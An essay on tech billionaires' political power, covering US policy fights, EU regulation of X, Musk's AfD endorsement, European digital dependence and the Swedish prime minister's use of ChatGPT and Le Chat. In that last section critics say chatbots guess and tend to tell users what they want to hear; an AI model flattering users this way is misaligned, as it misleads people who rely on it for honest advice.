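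Personnel can matter as much as money. Fortune's *How Peter Thiel’s network of right-wing techies* (2024) describes Thiel's associates moving into Trump's White House. Vice-President JD Vance had worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel had put $15 million into his 2022 Senate campaign. David Sacks, who had worked with Thiel at the payments company PayPal, became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. Thiel did not donate to Trump in 2024, so he would not appear on a list of that year's Trump donors.

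Billionaires also gain influence through the media. *The digital oligarchic public sphere* (Regilme, 2026) examines how they use their proprietary algorithms to shape public debate, which extends Pettersson's complaint about ranking from companies to their owners. In *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*, Krugman also discusses the purchase of older media and accuses Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, of buying the television network CBS to destroy it as an independent news source. Ellison's son David leads the company that bought CBS, and much of the money came from his father.

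Krugman also says that in 2024 Zuckerberg used his financial power to kill a bipartisan bill to protect children online. The bill passed the Senate 91 to 3 but never reached a vote in the House, despite wide public support. Meta did lobby hard against it, but civil-liberties groups also opposed it, and House Republican leaders said they feared censorship. Microsoft and Musk's X endorsed the bill, which put Musk and Zuckerberg on opposite sides.

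### Testing the word "oligarchy"

The charge of tech oligarchy holds only if these men win as a group and against opposition. Even the rich in general win less consistently than the term "oligarchy" implies. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) looked at 1,779 proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002 and found that the richest tenth and the middle class disagreed on only 185 of them. The rich got their way on 53 per cent of those. The men in the Rotunda are a much smaller group than the richest tenth, and they may get their way more often.

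Silicon Valley has had mixed results under Trump, and crypto has done best. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, and in July Congress passed a law that the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Large technology companies had also sought a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that same month to remove it from the budget bill. In September Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled foreign workers, whom technology companies hire in large numbers.

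The antitrust cases also went ahead. Zuckerberg lobbied for a settlement, but the government took Meta to trial in April 2025, three months after the inauguration. Meta won that November when a judge ruled that it had no monopoly, a decision in which the White House had no part. All this supports the view that these men adapt to power more than they hold it. But a president who can grant or refuse favours gives billionaires a reason to stay close to him. In December, after the Senate vote, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which gave the companies part of what Congress had refused them.

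The government's treatment of AI companies in 2026 is harder to reconcile with rule by technology billionaires. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, even though Altman had given a million dollars and attended the inauguration. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported.

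A defender of the charge can answer that Anthropic had no seat in the front row, and that a state captured by some billionaires might turn on their competitors. That reply is weak because Amazon and Google, which are large investors in Anthropic, also lost by its trouble. A better reply is that Vladimir Putin jailed Russia's richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003, and people still use the word "oligarchs" for the others, who kept their fortunes by staying loyal. This comparison justifies applying the word to individuals, but it undermines the larger claim that they control the state, since nobody thinks the oligarchs rule Putin. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr avoids this difficulty in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How to Survive the “Broligarchy”* by speaking of "techno-authoritarianism", a fusion of Trump's political project with Silicon Valley's technology. Her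 term doesn't specify which partner is in charge, and the events of 2026 suggest that it is the president.

The industry's employees did not follow their bosses to the right. In Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, Harris won about 68 per cent of the vote and Trump about 28. But employees have less power to restrain the owners than they once had. In 2018, protests by Google's staff led the company to give up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and the next year it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. If Slobodian is right about the walkouts of 2020, employees' politics even helped to push the owners towards Trump.

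Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, accepts the word oligarch but doubts that the new oligarchs are secure. Rich Americans have long been able to buy influence discreetly, helped by Supreme Court rulings that loosened the limits on political money. Musk and his peers have made themselves highly visible, which Müller thinks could make them easier to fight. His view soon gained some support. Musk's candidate lost in Wisconsin that April, and Senator Bernie Sanders drew very large crowds that spring to his "Fighting Oligarchy" tour.

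The Swedish writer Göran Greider goes further in *Jag är delägare i Space X* (2026). He predicts that the new global oligarchy will fall because it has no base in society, like the crown of a tree without roots. But he underestimates how many people now have a stake in it. Anyone with a pension in a global index fund, including many Swedes, owns a little of these companies and loses money when they do badly. Müller's more cautious claim also has a limit, because voters can defeat a candidate Zuckerberg supports but have no say in who controls Meta.

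## What the argument asks of Europe and Sweden

Europeans have even less say over Meta than Americans do, because they cannot vote for the government that regulates it in the United States. They can influence it mainly through the European Union, which sets conditions for companies that want to do business with its 450 million people. Pettersson's 2019 columns addressed governments and parties in general, and the EU has since adopted rules close to some of what she wanted.

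Her proposals here date from 2019, because no later column by her on these subjects has been found. No Swedish reply to her has been found either, and the Swedish writers quoted below discuss the same problems without addressing her.

### What became of her proposals

Her most concrete proposal, a ban on political advertising on social media, has largely come about in the EU, though no law requires it. A regulation that took full effect in October 2025 makes platforms label political ads, disclose who paid for them and limit the use of personal data to target them. Google and Meta decided that complying was too much trouble and stopped selling such ads in the EU, so Swedish parties had to prepare for the September 2026 election without them. Meta also stopped selling ads on social issues, which took away a cheap way for charities to reach people.

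Such a ban can achieve little alone, as Romania had already shown. TikTok has barred political ads since 2019, yet in November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of the country's presidential election after campaigning largely on TikTok. The constitutional court annulled the vote after intelligence documents described coordinated accounts and undeclared payments to influencers.

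On ranking, Pettersson pointed to the declaration by Reporters Without Borders. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on platforms' duties, meets some of the declaration's demands. It requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let users in the Netherlands keep such a feed once they had chosen it. But the law does not require platforms to rank posts for pluralism, and the experiment on X's feed gave reason to doubt that a choice of feed changes much for long-standing users.

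Breaking up the companies has proved harder. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology and said that selling part of that business seemed to be the only remedy, but it did not order a sale. Trump responded by threatening new tariffs. Data-labour unions are still only an idea.

Pettersson was much vaguer about what she wanted from political parties. She ended her column on politics and data by urging progressives to go "back upstream" and shape digital markets democratically, for the sake of redistribution, innovation and equality. She asked little of individual readers, which fits her view that a single user has no bargaining power.

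### Musk and the German election

On 20 December 2024 Musk wrote on X that only the AfD, Germany's main far-right party, could save the country. He repeated the endorsement in the newspaper Welt am Sonntag, whose opinion editor resigned over it, and in January he interviewed the party's leader, Alice Weidel, live on X and spoke by video at a party rally. A German government spokesperson, Christiane Hoffmann, said he was trying to influence the election, in a press report that Butterflies and Wheels' *Troubling interference* quotes. Other leaders disagreed about how to respond. Chancellor Olaf Scholz advised people not to "feed the troll", while the French president, Emmanuel Macron, accused Musk of supporting a reactionary international movement, as López recounts in *Are Tech Billionaires the New Global Political Actors?*

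Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, went further and told the World Economic Forum in Davos that tech billionaires aimed to "overthrow democracy" through their platforms. *Musk Derangement Syndrome Hits Europe* (2025), published by the American free-market think tank FEE, replies that billionaires do influence politics, but not through social media posts.

The German result mostly supports FEE. The AfD won 20.8 per cent on 23 February, double its 2021 share, but it was already polling at about 19 per cent before Musk's first post. The small rise that followed may have had other causes. On the evening of that post, a man drove a car into a Christmas market in Magdeburg, killing six people, and immigration then dominated much of the campaign.

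FEE's argument covers posts but not their ranking. The Commission said that the DSA did not forbid Musk to interview Weidel, but that X could not ignore the risks if its system gave the interview special reach. Pettersson draws a similar distinction between speech and amplification. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents on its ranking system and recent changes to it.

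### The fine against X

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for selling blue check marks that users took as proof of identity, keeping an inadequate archive of the ads it ran, and obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data. The fine was the first penalty under the DSA.

None of the three is about what people may say on X. Yet before the decision came out, Vice-President Vance complained that the EU was about to punish X for refusing to censor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people, and Musk said the EU should be abolished. Later that month the United States barred five Europeans from entry. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

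Censorship is a poor objection to this particular fine. Access to data lets the public learn more about a platform, as Graham and Andrejevic's difficulties with X had shown. The objection is stronger against the part of the case that the Commission left open, on whether X does enough against illegal content and manipulation. To decide that, officials have to judge how much harm a platform's handling of speech has done, and the Commission is a political body whose members have opinions about Musk.

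The fine was also small and late. At about $140 million, it was less than half of what Musk had spent on the 2024 American elections, and it came nine months after the German campaign ended. In February 2026, X asked the EU's General Court to annul it. By then the Commission had opened another investigation, into sexualised images made with X's chatbot Grok, and extended the older one to X's plan to use Grok's technology to rank posts.

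*Musk, Power, and the EU* (Alemanno and Veraldi, 2025) had collected answers from legal scholars and policy researchers on whether EU law could cope with Musk at all. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Europe vs. the Tech Plutocrats*, one contributor, Max von Thun, argued that American state power and the technology giants were converging, and called for bold, united enforcement. The reaction to the fine supports his claim, but it also makes unity harder, because governments that rely on American weapons and export markets have reason to avoid a dispute over check marks.

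### Leaving X

News organisations could leave X without waiting for the Commission. Sweden's public radio stopped using it in April 2023, and Pettersson's paper, Aftonbladet, followed in September. Dagens Nyheter, the country's leading liberal morning paper, stopped publishing there on 15 November 2024, ten days after Trump's election. Its editor-in-chief, Peter Wolodarski, said X had "increasingly merged" with Musk's and Trump's political ambitions, as eNCA's *End of an affair* reports. The Guardian had left two days earlier and called the platform "toxic", according to AFP's *End of a love affair* (2024). It is unknown what Pettersson thought of Aftonbladet's decision or what she did with any account of her own.

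Aftonbladet put its effort into TikTok instead. The Express Tribune notes that critics accuse TikTok of spreading disinformation too, and the Chinese company ByteDance owned it at the time. The news editor, Karin Schmidt, said it was important for the paper to be there. Aftonbladet can easily defend the decision as a way to find readers, but it would struggle to present it as a stand against irresponsible platforms.

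Bengt Johansson, a media researcher at the University of Gothenburg, sees the same difficulty in *Joining the Exodus?*. He grants that closing an account can signal a refusal to legitimise X, but finds that position awkward for anyone who stays on TikTok. He gives two reasons to remain: X is still good for breaking news and sport, and an active user reaches people who are not on other networks. But posts about migration, media or climate change draw many hostile replies. He decided to keep his account, read what others write and discuss handball and music.

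Many newsrooms made a similar compromise and stopped posting but kept reading, which may be the least effective choice. According to the blog essay *Democracy, right wing populism and social media* (2025), only about 15 per cent of Swedish internet users are active on X, against half on Facebook, but large media houses have used X to find out what matters in public debate and then reported on it. Pettersson made much the same point about Twitter in 2019. If both are right, journalists have more power over X than over Facebook, because much of X's importance comes from their coverage. A newspaper that stops posting on X but still builds articles on what politicians write there loses its own voice on the platform without reducing X's influence over the news agenda.

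### Digital dependence

European states, firms and media depend on digital services owned and controlled in the United States. A newspaper can stop posting on social media in an afternoon, but a government agency that keeps its records with Microsoft or Amazon may need years to move them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 per cent of the European market for cloud computing, the rental of storage and processing power over the internet. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra calls Europe a "digital colony" in an interview with Resvoll (2026), *Kaller Europa for en digital koloni*, and blames it for failing to build its own alternatives. She considers Norway's position even worse.

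In Sweden, Greider (2026), in *Sverige koloniseras av techjättarnas datacenter*, also uses the image of a colony to describe the tech giants' data centres, and asks why Swedes are so uncritical of the AI industry. Lundmark (2026), in *AI-datacenter tar över Sverige*, surveys the sites: Facebook in Luleå, Amazon in three towns west of Stockholm, and Microsoft in Gävle, Sandviken and Staffanstorp. A centre that Google may build in Timrå could need as much electricity as all of Stockholm. Lundmark doubts that the centres create many jobs and compares the rush for land to the Klondike.

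He also blames Swedish politicians, who helped the companies with grants, hidden tax relief and cheap electricity. In June 2017 three ministers wrote to the heads of Amazon, Facebook and Google, making promises that he thinks the state and the municipalities have been too willing to keep. The Social Democrats led the government at the time, so the letter is a good example of the neglect Pettersson complained of two years later. Sweden ended one of these benefits, the data centres' discount on electricity tax, in 2023.

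"Colony" is a misleading word for the buildings, since Sweden can tax them, refuse them a grid connection or reject new ones. The word fits the data better, because a 2018 American law lets US authorities require American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A server in Luleå therefore offers little more protection than one in Virginia. This makes Lundmark's concern about companies that answer to the American state more serious than his concern about land.

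In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court, which later chose to replace the company's office software with a German alternative. The pressure came from the president, and Microsoft is run by a hired manager who shows no sign of seeking political power. Washington likewise overruled Anthropic in June 2026, when it made the company withdraw two models.

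Pettersson's columns deal with a company's power over citizens, but digital dependence also gives one state power over another. Her remedies from 2019 would do little about that. If Facebook were split into ten companies, all ten would still be American, under the same president and the same laws.

The owner himself matters more with satellites. Norrtåg, which runs regional trains in northern Sweden, will be the first Swedish operator to install Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on all its trains. *Så byggs Musks makt in i Sverige* (Stakston, 2026) presents this as Musk's power being built into the country. The example is weak alone, because a passenger who loses the connection between Umeå and Luleå suffers little. It would be worrying if emergency services came to depend on the same supplier. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack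 on the Russian fleet, a decision a government would normally make.

Replacing such services is expensive. The EU's planned satellite network, IRIS², will cost about €10.6 billion for some 290 satellites, while Starlink already has thousands in orbit. A study for the Bertelsmann foundation estimated that the wider project of building European chips, cloud services and software would cost €300 billion over ten years. The Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by American technology companies, put the figure above €5 trillion. The group has an interest in a high estimate, but the gap also reflects uncertainty about how much Europe would have to replace.

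Europe starts from a weak position. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported in 2024 that only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies were European. A rule that forced public bodies to buy European technology could leave them paying more for worse products. Sweden is better placed than most European countries, with Ericsson in mobile networks and Spotify in music, but neither company can replace an American cloud provider.

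The European Policy Centre's *European sovereignty and the empire of technology* (2025) recommends regulating the present digital model while building an alternative. The EU has moved in that direction with a package of legislation on European data centres, chip production and the protection of sensitive data, which Staunstrup (2026) describes in *EU vill bli mer teknikoberoende*. It is probably most practical to start with courts, health records and defence, where losing access would do the most damage, and to leave ordinary office work until European products are good enough.

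### The prime minister's chatbots

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business daily Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. An Aftonbladet editorial said he had fallen for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". Coverage abroad credited the editorial to Signe Krantz, a writer for the leader page, which Pettersson does not edit.

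Krantz objected that chatbots guess and tend to tell users what they want to hear. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, worried that Kristersson would trust the system too much and said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." His spokesman answered that he entered no sensitive information and wanted only a rough idea. Krantz's and Dignum's criticisms concern reliability and accountability, and would apply equally to a chatbot owned by the Swedish state.

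The word "oligarchs" adds a claim about ownership, which fits only one of the two chatbots Kristersson uses. ChatGPT belongs to Sam Altman's OpenAI, but Le Chat comes from Mistral, a Paris company and one of Europe's best hopes for an alternative. Even Mistral, however, had raised American capital, from Andreessen Horowitz.

### Support and dependence

One week after his column on the data centres, Greider predicted that the oligarchy would fall because it lacked a social base. The two columns are hard to reconcile, because dependence can keep a company powerful long after it has lost public sympathy. Norrtåg did not need to admire Musk to buy from him, and a municipality that has set aside land and power for Google has reason to want the project to succeed, whatever its voters think of Silicon Valley.

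In *Är technokapitalet ett akut hot mot vårt nationella oberoende?*, Brandt asks whether elected politicians or tech oligarchs set the rules for Sweden's future. In the Swedish cases here, public bodies made the decisions: ministers courted the data centres, municipalities offered them land and a publicly owned railway company chose Starlink. They can reverse these decisions when a contract expires or a new project needs a permit, but someone has to want to, and Greider's prediction makes that seem less urgent than it is. Pettersson's appeal was vague, but she at least gave the task to progressive parties.
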